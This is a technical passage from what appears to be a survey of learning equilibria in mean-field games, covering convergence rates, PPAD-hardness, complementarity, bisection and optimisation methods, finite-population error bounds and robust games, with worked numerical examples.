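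The theorem requires every policy to have a single stationary distribution that the population approaches from any starting distribution, so it does not apply to the epidemic. It also requires a positive minimum probability for every action, mixing, and a regulariser strong enough to make the policy update a contraction.

In this version, a central controller learns from one agent's data and gives every agent the same policy. Yardim and colleagues also analyse independent learning, where each agent uses only its own data. Random errors then make the agents' policies drift apart, so agents evaluate their policies against a population that differs from the one the theory assumes. The bound on the number of steps rises to ε^(−2−a), where a depends on the game and is zero only if the game is smooth enough. With a = 1, halving the error takes eight times as many steps instead of four.

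The extra exponent is plausible because the number of rounds grows as log(1/ε), so a disagreement that grows by a constant factor each round grows by a power of 1/ε overall. But Yardim and colleagues suggest that the extra exponent may be an artefact of their proof.

### What the rates count

| Method | Steps for error ε, up to logarithms | Target | Must the environment accept a chosen μ? |
|---|---|---|---|
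| Zaman and colleagues | ε^(−4) | smoothed equilibrium | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, off-policy | ε^(−2) | original equilibrium | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, on-policy | ε^(−2) | smoothed equilibrium | yes |
| Yardim and colleagues, central controller | ε^(−2), with a further error of order 1/√N | regularised equilibrium | no |
| Yardim and colleagues, independent | ε^(−2−a), with a further error of order 1/√N | regularised equilibrium | no |

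When many agents act at once, each time step produces one sample per agent. Zaman and colleagues note that bringing 1/√N down to ε takes about ε^(−2) agents. If each acts for ε^(−2) steps, together they generate ε^(−4) samples, as many as Sandbox learning needs. Using many agents therefore saves time but not necessarily data.

A rate for reaching a regularised equilibrium also gives little information about the original game. Getting close to the original equilibrium would require reducing the regularisation along with the error. Zeng and colleagues estimate that this would double the exponents, from 4 to 8 for Sandbox learning and from 2 to 4 for policy mirror ascent. Even these slower rates are hypothetical, because the contraction usually fails when regularisation is weak. Zeng and colleagues' own method reaches the original equilibrium in ε^(−4) steps, but only in fully herding games.

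Any method that learns from samples needs at least on the order of ε^(−2) of them in general, because estimating even one probability to within ε takes that many. Some newer bounds are much larger. *Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* analyses TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and obtains a bound of ε^(−6), so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. Nearly all of the samples are used for the policy updates. The population update needs only about ε^(−2) samples, but it relies on an oracle.

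### When agents ignore one another

Yardim's independent agents aim for an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. In *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) study the outcome when each player in a finite group runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment.

What a player can learn depends on what it observes. It may see everyone's state, its own state plus the population distribution, its own state plus a rough summary of the distribution, or only its own state. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a player who sees its own state and the distribution faces an ordinary Markov decision process if all the others use the same stationary policy. This is because, when the others all behave alike, it only matters how many of them are in each state, not which ones.

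It matters which neighbour is where if the neighbours behave differently. Suppose a player has two neighbours, one at place A and one at place B, and that one of them always changes places while the other never moves. Both will be at B next if the mover is now at A, and at A if the mover is now at B. The head counts are the same in either case, so they don't determine what happens next.

The player then faces a partially observed problem, but under mild conditions its value estimates still converge if everyone keeps a stationary policy. Yongacoglu and colleagues call the limits subjective value functions. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's policy is nearly optimal according to that player's subjective values.

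Such a policy may be far from the best one available. Suppose other drivers crowd road A every second day, so that it is worth 0 on those days and 1 on the others, while road B is always worth 0.6. A driver who doesn't keep track of the days finds that A is worth 0.5 on average and settles for B. A driver who remembered the pattern could take A on the uncrowded days and B on the rest, and average 0.8.

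Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that a subjective equilibrium exists when players see either everyone's state or their own state and the distribution, and they give an algorithm that leads players to one. Players hold their policies fixed for long phases while they estimate values. At the end of each phase, players whose policies look good enough keep them, and the others may switch. Players can end up with different policies. The result gives no bound on how long this takes. It also means that independent learners can stop changing their behaviour without having reached a Nash equilibrium.

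### Neighbours that share policies

Letting agents communicate with their neighbours is a middle way between a central controller and complete independence. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023) adds a communication step to Yardim's independent algorithm. After updating its policy, each agent sends the policy and a score to all agents within a certain radius. It then uses a softmax over the scores to choose between its own policy and those it has received. Agents can repeat this communication step for C rounds.

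Sharing policies helps in theory even if their scores are meaningless, as long as the scores make some policies more likely to be adopted than others. Fewer distinct policies then remain, so each agent learns in a population closer to one with a single policy. The error bound lies between those for independent and centralised learning. On a fixed, connected network where agents always adopt the policy with the highest score, the share of the gap to centralised learning that remains after C rounds of sharing is roughly (1 − 1/d)^C, where d is the largest number of links separating any two agents. For d = 10, one round leaves 90% of the gap and five rounds leave 59%. After ten rounds, all agents have the same policy and the gap is zero.

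In practice, Benjamin and Abate found that none of the three algorithms learned in a reasonable time with the settings the theorems require. They added a replay buffer, which stores past steps and reuses them many times in random order. This allowed them to drop the entropy bonus and the waiting between TD updates, but the guarantees no longer apply. They also made the scores meaningful by basing them on each policy's estimated return, so better policies spread.

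In a grid game where agents earn more by gathering in one place, independent agents hardly learned. With a single round of communication, networked agents matched and sometimes beat the centralised version, except when the radius was only 20% of the grid's diagonal. A central learner gives every agent the same noisy update, whereas networked agents can select the better updates from many agents.

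Both games in the main experiments reward agents for doing the same thing, which also gives agents a reason to share their policies. Copying could do harm in games where agents want to avoid each other. In the left–right game, for example, everyone would copy the policy of going to the emptier side and crowd it.

Communication can also help agents estimate the population distribution. A follow-up paper, *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2024), uses neural networks and policies that take this distribution as an input. Each agent estimates the distribution from what it sees locally and improves the estimate by exchanging information with its neighbours. The advantage of communication over independent learning was even larger than with tabular methods.

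*Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) instead reduces how much must be estimated by assuming that the population affects rewards and transitions only through a few unknown numbers, such as average congestion. The method learns these numbers from recorded paths of representative agents and samples of finite populations. It works offline and cannot try actions missing from the data, so its bound on what an agent could gain by deviating holds only if the data cover the relevant behaviour. With networks of equal size, it outperformed methods that make less use of the population's structure. Given enough data, it performed nearly as well as methods that know the true distribution.

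## How hard the problem is in general, and which structures make it easier

Besides continuous rewards and transitions, all the convergence guarantees so far assume contraction, monotonicity, a potential or herding. Yardim and colleagues' 2024 paper on tractability shows that some such assumption is probably unavoidable. If rewards and transitions are only Lipschitz in μ, computing a stationary equilibrium is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

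### Problems that always have a solution

With continuous rewards and transitions, a stationary equilibrium always exists, so the difficulty is finding it. The complexity class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, contains problems of this type. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, uses a huge set of points with arrows between them. Each point has at most one incoming and one outgoing arrow, and a short program returns the neighbours of any point. Given one point with an outgoing arrow and no incoming one, the task is to find another point with exactly one arrow.

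Such a point must exist. A path that follows the arrows cannot revisit a point, because some point would then have one more incoming arrow than allowed, and it cannot go on forever, because the set is finite. But with 100-bit labels there are about 10^30 points, and following the path at a billion steps per second could take 40 trillion years.

A problem is in PPAD if one can efficiently translate it into End-of-the-Line. It is PPAD-complete if one can also efficiently translate End-of-the-Line into it, so a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows at most as a power of the input's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. The usual conjecture is that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved this.

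### Why one policy is hard enough

Yardim and colleagues prove that even when the policy is fixed, finding a distribution that stays unchanged under it is PPAD-complete. This makes equilibria hard to find too, because in a game with only one action, every stationary distribution is an equilibrium.

Their proof starts from a generalized circuit, a set of V nodes that each hold a number between 0 and 1. Gates determine these numbers by setting a node to 0 or 1, to a weighted sum of two nodes (cut off at 0 and 1), or to the result of a comparison, which is 1 if one node is clearly smaller than another and 0 if it is clearly larger. Gates may form loops, so one cannot always compute the values in order. Finding values that satisfy every gate to within a certain constant ε is PPAD-complete.

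The proof turns the circuit into a population with one base state and one further state for each gate:

- An agent in a gate's state always returns to the base state at the next step.
- An agent in the base state moves to the state of gate v with probability θ · g / μ(base), where θ = 1/(8V) and g is the gate's output. The inputs to g are the shares of the population in the input nodes' states, divided by θ.
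- Otherwise, the agent stays in the base state.

In a stationary distribution, the share of agents in a gate's state equals the share arriving there, which is μ(base) · θ · g / μ(base) = θ · g. Dividing it by θ gives the gate's value. To keep the probabilities below 1, the construction replaces μ(base) in the denominator with ¼ whenever μ(base) is below ¼. This never happens in a stationary distribution, because all agents outside the base state return there at the next step, so at least half of the agents are in it.

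Suppose that gate A outputs 1 and gate B outputs A − B. The only solution is B = ½. With V = 2, θ is 1/16, and the stationary distribution has 1/16 of the agents in A's state, 1/32 in B's and 29/32 in the base state. Dividing B's share by θ gives ½. Finding the stationary distribution therefore amounts to solving the circuit, which is easy here but hard with thousands of gates in long loops.

Each gate's state holds at most 1/(8V) of the population, so the shares must be very accurate. The theorem allows an error in each state of at most a constant divided by the number of states. The comparison gates also need transition probabilities that depend strongly on the population. Near a tie, a transition probability changes at least 8/ε times as fast as the shares it compares, so these games are far from contractive. Entropy regularisation does not help because only one policy is available.

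Equilibria can be hard to find even when the crowd does not affect how agents move. Yardim and colleagues prove this for games with two time steps and rewards that are linear in μ, by encoding a two-player game in the population. Half of the agents start as player 1 and half as player 2. Each agent picks a strategy, moves to the corresponding state, and earns that strategy's average payoff against the other half. In equilibrium, the strategy mixtures of the two halves form a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game.

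The same idea works for stationary games if agents restart in a randomly drawn role after each payoff. Computing M(π) is then only a linear problem, but finding an equilibrium is still as hard as solving the two-player game. In the linear case, the required accuracy is part of the input, so a fast algorithm for moderate accuracy could still exist.

### What worst-case hardness means in practice

If the conjecture is right, no algorithm is fast on every Lipschitz game, but a particular game may still be easy to solve. The hard games encode arbitrary circuits, with each transition tuned to the population shares in a few specific states. A road network or a market usually has a more regular structure.

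The result also concerns growth with the number of states, so a game as small as the two-state epidemic can still be easy.

This result means that any theorem guaranteeing fast convergence must have assumptions that exclude the hard games, and that good performance on a few test games does not show that a method works in general. Three further kinds of structure make the problem easier.

### Games in which agents follow the crowd upwards

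A game has strategic complementarities if higher behaviour by others makes higher behaviour more worthwhile. For example, protecting a computer pays off more when the other computers on the network are also secure. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, develop the theory for stationary games whose states and actions are numbers. They call a population μ′ higher than μ if, for every level, at least as many agents are at or above it. The main condition on rewards is

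r(s′, a′, μ′) − r(s, a, μ′) ≥ r(s′, a′, μ) − r(s, a, μ)

whenever s′ ≥ s, a′ ≥ a and μ′ is higher than μ. So the gain from a higher state and action grows with the population. Similar conditions apply to the transitions and to the interaction between an agent's own state and action.

A higher population then leads to a higher best response, which leads to a higher population in the next round. If all agents start in the lowest state, the population after one round cannot be lower than where it started. Since the loop preserves order, the population after two rounds is at least as high as after one, and so on, so the sequence never falls and therefore converges. Order preservation also keeps it from rising above any equilibrium, so its limit is the smallest one. If all agents start in the highest state, the sequence converges downward to the largest equilibrium. These are the smallest and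 largest among equilibria whose policies prescribe higher actions in higher states.

A small security game shows both runs. A computer is either secure (s = 1) or exposed (s = 0), and m is the share of computers that are secure. A secure computer receives a reward of 1 + 2m per step, and maintenance (a = 1) reduces the reward by c. The probability of being secure at the next step is 0.2 + 0.2s + 0.3a + 0.2m. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation implies that maintenance raises the expected discounted reward by about 0.33 · (1 + 2m) before subtracting c.

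- If c = 0.7, maintenance pays once more than 56% of computers are secure. Starting from 0%, the share rises to 20%, 28% and 31% and settles at 33%, with no maintenance. Starting from 100%, it falls to 90%, 86% and 84% and settles at 83%, with everyone doing maintenance. There is also an equilibrium at 56%, which neither run finds.
- If c = 0.5, the threshold is 26%. Starting from 0%, the share rises to 20% and 28%, then jumps to 61% when everyone begins maintenance, and settles at 83%. The run from 100% also ends there, so this is the only equilibrium.

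The jump in the best response is harmless because it goes in the direction the population is already moving. But in the epidemic, agents become less careful when others are more careful, so the jump reverses the population's movement and causes a cycle.

Adlakha and Johari use the one-step update, in which agents respond to the current population as if it were permanent. They consider this a plausible description of how people adapt, for example after a new security technology appears. Their theorem requires rewards and transitions to be continuous, but it does not require a contraction. They also show that making higher states and actions more rewarding, for example by subsidizing security, never lowers the smallest or the largest equilibrium.

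*Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Lee, Rengarajan and colleagues, 2020) combines this loop with Q-learning. Its agents "tremble", meaning that with a small fixed probability they take an action other than the one they prefer. Trembling provides the exploration that learning needs, and agents account for it when they value an action. In an online version, a real population provides the data, and the one-step update happens automatically as the agents act.

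Their convergence theorem is stated for any starting distribution, but it fails for some. Suppose there are three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and actions have no effect. At each step, the new share at level 1 or above is the old share at level 2 plus 30 percentage points, and the new share at level 2 is the old share at level 1 or above minus 30 percentage points, with cut-offs where needed. Both rules preserve order. But a population with shares of 50%, 10% and 40% moves to 30%, 50% and 20% and then back again, so it never converges. The monotone argument needs a starting distribution from which the first move is entirely up or entirely down, such as one of the extremes.

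The argument gives no convergence rate either. Lee and colleagues explain that the number of rounds is hard to bound because the proof relies on order instead of contraction. Their bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of rounds unless they assume contraction. The bound also requires movement to change smoothly with the Q-values, a condition that fails at ties for the same reason as in Zhang and colleagues' off-policy method.

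Adlakha and Johari call complementarity "brittle" and show that it can fail when an action simply adds to the state. For example, an agent who only values reaching level 2 gains from a higher action or a higher starting state, but gains nothing more from having both. A change of variables can sometimes restore complementarity, for instance by letting the agent choose its target level instead of its effort.

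In Lee and colleagues' main example, agents protect their health against an infection. The example has such additive movement and does not meet their definition as written, but their algorithms still converged. With 25 health levels and 1,000 agents, three versions of the method reached the same distribution, while agents that learned independently ended up less healthy.

### When the crowd matters through one number

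In many economic models, agents respond only to a single aggregate, such as average production or the share of available drivers. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2025) shows that bisection then finds a stationary equilibrium. Let m be the aggregate, which lies between a and b. For each guess m, the algorithm solves the decision problem with a small entropy bonus, computes the stationary distribution of the resulting policy with the aggregate in the transitions fixed at m, and calculates the aggregate F(m) that this distribution produces. An equilibrium is a solution of F(m) = m.

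F(a) cannot be below a, and F(b) cannot be above b. Since F is continuous, F(m) = m for some m between a and b. The algorithm evaluates F at the midpoint m of the interval. If F(m) is smaller than m, it keeps the lower half, and otherwise the upper half. Each half it keeps contains an equilibrium, and ten rounds shrink the interval by a factor of about 1,000. The slope of F does not matter, so the method needs neither contraction nor monotonicity.

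In the epidemic, m is the infected share. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, where repeated best response with the full update swings between about 0% and 80%, bisection tries

50%, 25%, 12.5%, 18.8%, 15.6%, 14.1%, 13.3%, 12.9%

and approaches the smoothed equilibrium at 13.0%. The method requires only one stationary distribution for each fixed m. The epidemic satisfies this, because a fixed m also fixes the risk of infection. Full activity has two stationary distributions only when the risk changes with the population.

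Bisection also avoids the trade-off between convergence and accuracy. It needs the entropy bonus only to make F continuous, and any positive temperature does that. With τ = 0.001, five actions and γ = 0.9, the bound on exploitability is 0.016, and bisection still converges.

When P and r are unknown, Light estimates the policy with Q-learning and the distribution from a separate simulated path. The algorithm stops when the estimated gap between m and F(m) is at most a tolerance δ. As long as the sampling error in this gap stays below δ, the algorithm never discards the wrong half. In a model of retailers on an online marketplace, the version with known P and r typically needed 10 to 15 rounds. Light used it to compute equilibria for 65 combinations of fees. The platform generally earned most with high transaction fees and cheap storage, because cheap storage led retailers to keep more stock.

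With two or more numbers, checking a midpoint no longer shows which region to keep. Light instead divides the space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, estimates F at the corners, and interpolates between them. Some triangle must contain a fixed point of the interpolated map, and the algorithm refines the estimates at that triangle's corners. With a fine enough grid, the output eventually stays close to some smoothed equilibrium.

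In one application, households in two groups compare their wealth with their own group's average. Doubling income dispersion widened the gap between the groups' average wealth from 0.55 to 0.99 but barely changed total capital.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of aggregates. With 40 intervals per dimension, two aggregates require 1,681 grid corners and five require about 116 million. This is consistent with the hardness result, whose circuits make agents respond to many separate shares. Light also does not establish which equilibrium the method finds when there are several.

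### Equilibrium as a minimisation problem

Another approach assumes little about the game and turns the equilibrium conditions into a single objective. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *MF-OMO*, do this for games with a fixed number of steps. They work with the occupation measure L, which gives the share of agents in state s taking action a at each time t. They add values vₜ(s) and shortfalls zₜ(s, a) ≥ 0, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one. An equilibrium satisfies three conditions:

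- L follows the transition probabilities from the given initial distribution.
- zₜ(s, a) = vₜ(s) − rₜ(s, a, Lₜ) − Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, Lₜ) · vₜ₊₁(s′)
- Σ Lₜ(s, a) · zₜ(s, a) = 0, so agents take only actions with no shortfall.

The last two conditions come from linear programming. For a fixed population, v is an upper bound on what an agent can earn, and Guo and Laurière show that the difference between this bound and the agent's actual reward equals the sum in the third condition. Adding the squared errors in the first two conditions to this sum gives the objective, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. This holds without assuming contraction, monotonicity or uniqueness.

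Projected gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill and then moves back to the nearest permitted point. It can find different equilibria from different starting points, as a one-step game with two places shows. Each agent's reward is the share of agents at its own place, and p ≥ ½ is the share on the left. If v and z always have their exact values, the objective is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is zero at p = ½ and p = 1 and highest at p = ¾. Descent therefore ends with everyone on the left if 90% of agents start there, and with an even split if 60% do. Repeated best response would miss the even split because it would move everyone to the left from either start.

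The objective is generally not convex, so descent can stop at a local minimum where the conditions almost hold but no equilibrium is nearby. *MF-OMO* proves convergence only from starting points close enough to an equilibrium, and nobody knows in advance how close that is. If there are finitely many equilibria, suitable starting points lead to each of them. A failed run is easy to recognise because the objective stays above zero.

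A small positive value of the objective is harder to interpret. If the objective is at most ε², exploitability is at most C · ε + ε². With ten states, five actions, T = 20, rewards of at most 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, and transitions that don't depend on the population, C is about 1.7 million. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.01 would then require an objective below about 4 × 10^(−17), so calculating exploitability directly is more practical.

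If rewards are linear in L and transitions don't depend on the population, an equilibrium can be found by solving finitely many linear programs. For every time, state and action, either L or z must be zero, and fixing which one is zero makes the remaining conditions linear. A game with two steps, ten states and five actions has up to 2^100 such choices, so this method is consistent with the hardness result for two-step games with linear rewards.

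One can write the same conditions for a stationary game by dropping the time index and multiplying the next value by γ. If v is exact, the exploitability is the sum in the third condition divided by 1 − γ. But the theorems in *MF-OMO* cover only a finite horizon.

Hu and Zhang (2024), in *MF-OML*, obtain convergence from any starting point by adding Lasry–Lions monotonicity. They again assume a finite horizon and transitions that ignore the crowd, so the set of possible occupation measures is fixed and convex. Each iteration moves L a distance α in the direction of the current rewards and then projects it back onto this set. Suppose the game is strongly monotone with constant λ, meaning that the sum in the monotonicity condition is at most −λ times the squared distance between two populations. If C is now the Lipschitz constant of the rewards, each iteration multiplies the squared distance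 to the equilibrium by at most

1 − 2αλ + α²C²

which is below 1 for small enough α. With λ = 0.5, C = 1 and α = 0.5, it is 0.75.

The learning version has N real agents play M episodes. In each episode, one randomly chosen agent explores while the others follow the current policy. Under strong monotonicity, the average deviation from equilibrium per episode is at most of order M^(−1/4) + N^(−1/2), up to logarithms. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many episodes, and the second shrinks only with more agents. If the game is monotone but not strongly so, the bound becomes M^(−1/12) + N^(−1/6). Halving the first term then takes 4,096 times as many episodes, and halving the second takes 64 times as many agents.

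## What the equilibrium says about a finite population or an inaccurate model

A mean-field equilibrium is exact only if the population is infinite and the model is correct. A real market may have only a few dozen firms, and a model's transition probabilities are usually estimates. In both cases, the practical question is how much one player could gain by abandoning the mean-field policy while everyone else keeps to it.

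### The game with N players

In the finite game, N players start in states drawn independently from the equilibrium distribution μ, and all of them follow the equilibrium policy π. Their rewards and transitions depend on μ̂, the actual share of players in each state. The policy is a δ-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than δ in expected total reward by switching to another policy while the others keep following π.

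The finite game differs from the infinite one because μ̂ is random and its fluctuations can carry the population away from μ over time. A single player's influence on μ̂ is usually much smaller than these fluctuations.

In their 2024 paper on tractability, Yardim and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on how much a player can gain by deviating to a policy that depends only on the player's own state. A driver who could also see that a road is unusually empty today might gain more.

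### When the error shrinks as 1/√N

The upper bound requires the population update to be non-expansive. This means that if two populations follow the same policy, one step never increases the distance between them. The most that a player can gain is then of order

(1 − γ)^(−3) / √N

The proof follows the sampling noise through the game:

- With S states, the initial μ̂ differs from μ by at most 2√S/√N on average. Each step adds at most the same amount of new noise, and the update doesn't amplify the old noise. After t steps, the expected distance is therefore at most (t + 1) · 2√S/√N, apart from terms of order 1/N.
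- If all players conform, the error in a player's expected reward at step t is proportional to this distance. Adding up the discounted errors gives a total of order (1 − γ)^(−2)/√N.
- For a deviating player, the noise also changes the transition probabilities at every step, and these changes accumulate in the player's own state. The error at step t can therefore grow like t², which gives a total of order (1 − γ)^(−3)/√N.
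- Since π is optimal in the infinite game, the gain from deviating in the finite game is at most the sum of these two totals.

This bound can be too large to be useful. With a constant of 1, γ = 0.9 and N = 10,000, it is 1,000/100 = 10, which is also the most a player can earn in total if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With this constant, the bound is informative only if N is larger than (1 − γ)^(−4), which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9 and 100 million for γ = 0.99. The constant in the proof is usually larger than 1. With ten states and rewards and transitions that have Lipschitz constant 1 in μ, the bound in the first example is about 100.

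The bound is much tighter if the crowd affects rewards but not transitions. The players' states then remain independent draws from μ, so the noise doesn't accumulate. The same argument gives an error of order 1/((1 − γ)√N), or 0.1 in the example.

### When small imbalances grow

If the update can amplify differences, the error may shrink far more slowly. Yardim and colleagues show this with a game that has six states and two actions, A and B. In each round, a player starts on the left or the right and chooses an action. It then moves to one of four states that record its side and its choice, and collects its reward there. Finally, it is assigned a new side at random. If a share x of these players was on the left, each of them goes to the right with probability

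½ + 3 · (x − ½)

cut off at 0 and 1. A 51–49 split therefore becomes 47–53 on average, which triples the imbalance. A round takes two steps, and at any time about half of the population is choosing while the other half is collecting rewards.

Action A is a bet that the player's own side is the fuller one. Its reward is the share of players on the player's side divided by the share on the fuller side. Action B's reward is the same ratio for the opposite side. When an infinite population is evenly split, both rewards are 1. A small additional reward for the less popular action makes an even mix of A and B the only equilibrium.

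With 10,000 players, about 5,000 are choosing at the start, and they typically split about 50.7% to 49.3%. If each round follows its average, the fuller side's share of these players grows to 52.1%, 56.4%, 69.1% and then 100%. After that, they all switch sides every round. Action A now gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, so a player that mixes evenly earns ½ per round on average, while one that always chooses A earns 1. The player doesn't need to know which side is fuller to choose A, because most players are on the fuller side. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the small extra rewards, a player that starts on one of the two sides earns about 3.5 in total by mixing and 4.6 by always choosing A.

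To allow for noise, the proof relies only on the imbalance doubling in each round. An imbalance of order 1/√N then takes about log₂ √N rounds, or log₂ N steps, to reach full size. Gains after that point are discounted by γ^(log₂ N) = N^(−log₂(1/γ)), which is the order of the lower bound. The bound holds for γ above 1/√2, or about 0.71, where it shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. The table ignores constants.

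| γ | N | 1/√N | Lower bound | Increase in N needed to halve the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 96 times |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 6 × 10^20 times |

The theorem uses a slightly different game for each N, because the proof makes the reward for the less popular action smaller as N grows. This is probably a convenience, because the other players use both actions equally often and a deviating player therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring that reward.

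The even split is a stationary distribution, but it is unstable, so even an infinite population would move away from it after a tiny disturbance. One can check for this by simulating a finite population under the equilibrium policy and seeing whether it stays near μ.

Yardim and colleagues prove a similar result for a game with a fixed number of steps H. The possible gain from deviating from the mean-field solution grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a billion for 30 steps. They also note that this finite game has a good approximate equilibrium in a different policy, which is the same at every step. The gain per step from deviating from that policy is at most of order (log N)/H.

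### Very patient players

As γ approaches 1, the exponent log₂(1/γ) goes to zero, so in the limit the error no longer vanishes as N grows. In the average-reward version of the six-state game, the players end up on the same side after on the order of log N steps. A player that always chooses A then gains ½ every two steps forever, for any N.

The same can happen in less artificial games, such as the epidemic with five activity levels. With γ = 0.9 and a finite population, the infected share fluctuates around its equilibrium of 10.6%, typically by about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 players and 9 points with 100. These fluctuations are three times as large as the sampling error for independent players, because a disturbance shrinks by only about 1% per step. With 100 players, the disease is therefore likely to die out by chance fairly soon.

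In any finite population, the disease dies out eventually. In the average-reward version, the equilibrium policy has a mean activity of 0.21, and players who follow it continue to limit their activity after the disease has gone. A player that is always fully active then earns 1 per step instead of 0.21. Its long-run gain from deviating is therefore 0.79 per step for every finite N, although the gain is zero in the infinite game.

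This lower bound is consistent with earlier theorems, which fix γ below 1 and let N go to infinity. Yardim and colleagues list such results by Saldi and colleagues from 2018, Cui and Koeppl, and Anahtarci and colleagues. These results show that the possible gain goes to zero, but not how fast. The lower bound also goes to zero for every fixed γ below 1, but very slowly when γ is close to 1.

A 2013 result by Carmona and Delarue does give a rate for a class of continuous-time games. If states have d dimensions, the error with N players is of order N^(−1/(d+4)). In three dimensions, reducing the error tenfold takes ten million times as many players.

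### When the model is wrong

An error in the model can matter even in an infinite population, because it affects everyone at once. Suppose the infection rate in the epidemic (the factor 0.5 in the risk of infection) is really 0.6, but everyone follows the policy computed for 0.5. The infected share then settles at 25.5% instead of 10.6%, so a 20% error in one parameter more than doubles it.

Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, addresses this problem by replacing the single transition model with an uncertainty set. For each state, action and population, the set contains all the distributions of the next state that the agent considers possible. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward, as if an adversary picked the transition probabilities. The Bellman equation becomes

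V(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′, μ) + γ · V(s′)]

where P ranges over the uncertainty set for s, a and μ. For a fixed μ, repeated substitution converges as fast as it does for the ordinary equation.

A stationary robust equilibrium consists of a population μ, a policy π and a transition model p that satisfy three conditions:

- π has the best worst-case reward when the population is at μ.
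- p is a worst case for π.
- μ stays unchanged when everyone follows π and the transitions follow p.

Wang proves that such an equilibrium exists if the uncertainty sets are closed and convex and vary continuously with μ, and rewards are continuous in μ. The proof again applies Kakutani's theorem, this time to all three parts together.

In the epidemic, suppose agents know only that the infection rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst case for a susceptible agent is 0.6. At that rate, susceptible agents are indifferent when 8.8% of the population is infected, and the lasting-epidemic equilibrium has a mean activity of 0.183 instead of 0.224. The table shows the results when everyone keeps to one of these policies, after any lasting epidemic has settled.

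| True infection rate | Infected share, ordinary policy | Total reward, ordinary policy | Infected share, robust policy | Total reward, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 2.2 | 0% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | −2.2 | 0% | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 25.5% | −8.5 | 8.8% | −1.9 |

The robust policy does slightly worse than the non-robust one if the true rate is 0.4 and much better if it is 0.5 or 0.6. But the third condition requires the population to be stationary under the worst case, not under the true model. If the true rate is 0.5, robust agents are cautious enough to eliminate the disease, so the population never settles at the 8.8% they planned for. Each agent could then raise its total reward from 1.8 to 10 by being fully active, so the policy is not an equilibrium of the true game.

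### Computing a robust equilibrium

Wang's algorithm is repeated best response damped with a constant weight α, except that each round solves the robust Bellman equation and updates μ by one step under the worst-case transitions. The computation per round doesn't depend on the number of players, whereas the computation needed to solve a general robust game with N players typically grows exponentially with N.

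Convergence requires ρ_mix + L_K < 1. ρ_mix is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the next-state distributions of agents that start in different states. L_K measures how strongly an agent's movement changes with μ, including the effects of μ through the agent's policy and the worst case. With ρ = ρ_mix + L_K, each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − α(1 − ρ). If ρ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, 44 rounds are enough to reduce the error by a factor of 100.

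As in ordinary games, jumps in the best response can violate this condition. The worst case can also jump. For example, an L1 uncertainty set with radius 0.2 lets the adversary move up to 10 percentage points of probability from the best next states to the worst one. If a different state becomes the worst, that probability suddenly moves to it. Wang also describes a softmax version of the algorithm, which removes the jumps in the policy and converges under weaker assumptions.

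The experiments use a ring of states, one of which is the goal. Agents can stay or try to move clockwise, and they earn a reward for reaching the goal but lose some of it to congestion. Wang compares the robust equilibrium with the ordinary one as the uncertainty set grows, using L1 sets and sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With both, the worst-case reward falls much more sharply for the ordinary equilibrium than for the robust one, as expected, since the robust policy is designed for the worst case. The comparison doesn't show how either policy would perform under the errors of a real simulator.

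### Robust games with finitely many players

The equilibrium definition takes the worst case with μ held fixed, so the adversary can only affect one agent's movement. In the N-player game, it can also hurt a player by affecting how the other players move. Wang proves that this can cause an error that does not shrink as N grows.

The proof uses a game with two states, 0 and 1, in which the adversary can send players to either state. The reward for participating is 1 − κ · μ(1), where μ(1) is the share of players in state 1, and the reward for staying out is 0. In one robust equilibrium, everyone is in state 0 and participates, and each player receives a reward of 1 per step. The adversary can't lower a single agent's reward by moving it, because the reward depends on the share of players in state 1 and not on the agent's own state.

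With N players, however, in the worst case they all move to state 1 after the first step. If γ = 0.9 and κ = 2, a participating player's total reward is then −8 instead of the expected 10. Staying out would give it 0, so it can gain 8 by deviating, however large N is. In general, the gain is (γκ − 1)/(1 − γ) whenever κ is greater than 1/γ.

This uncertainty set is extreme because it contains every possible transition. The game has a second robust equilibrium, in which everyone is in state 1 and stays out, and no player can gain by deviating from it in the N-player game. The example therefore shows that some but not all robust equilibria fail in finite populations.

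To obtain a positive result, Wang assumes that a deviating player's experience in the finite game approaches its experience in the mean-field model. If the difference at step t is at most C · (1 + t)/√N, a player can gain at most

2 · (2R + L_r) · C / ((1 − γ)² · √N)

where R is the largest absolute reward and L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward in μ. With R = L_r = C = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 6 for 10,000 players and 0.6 for a million.

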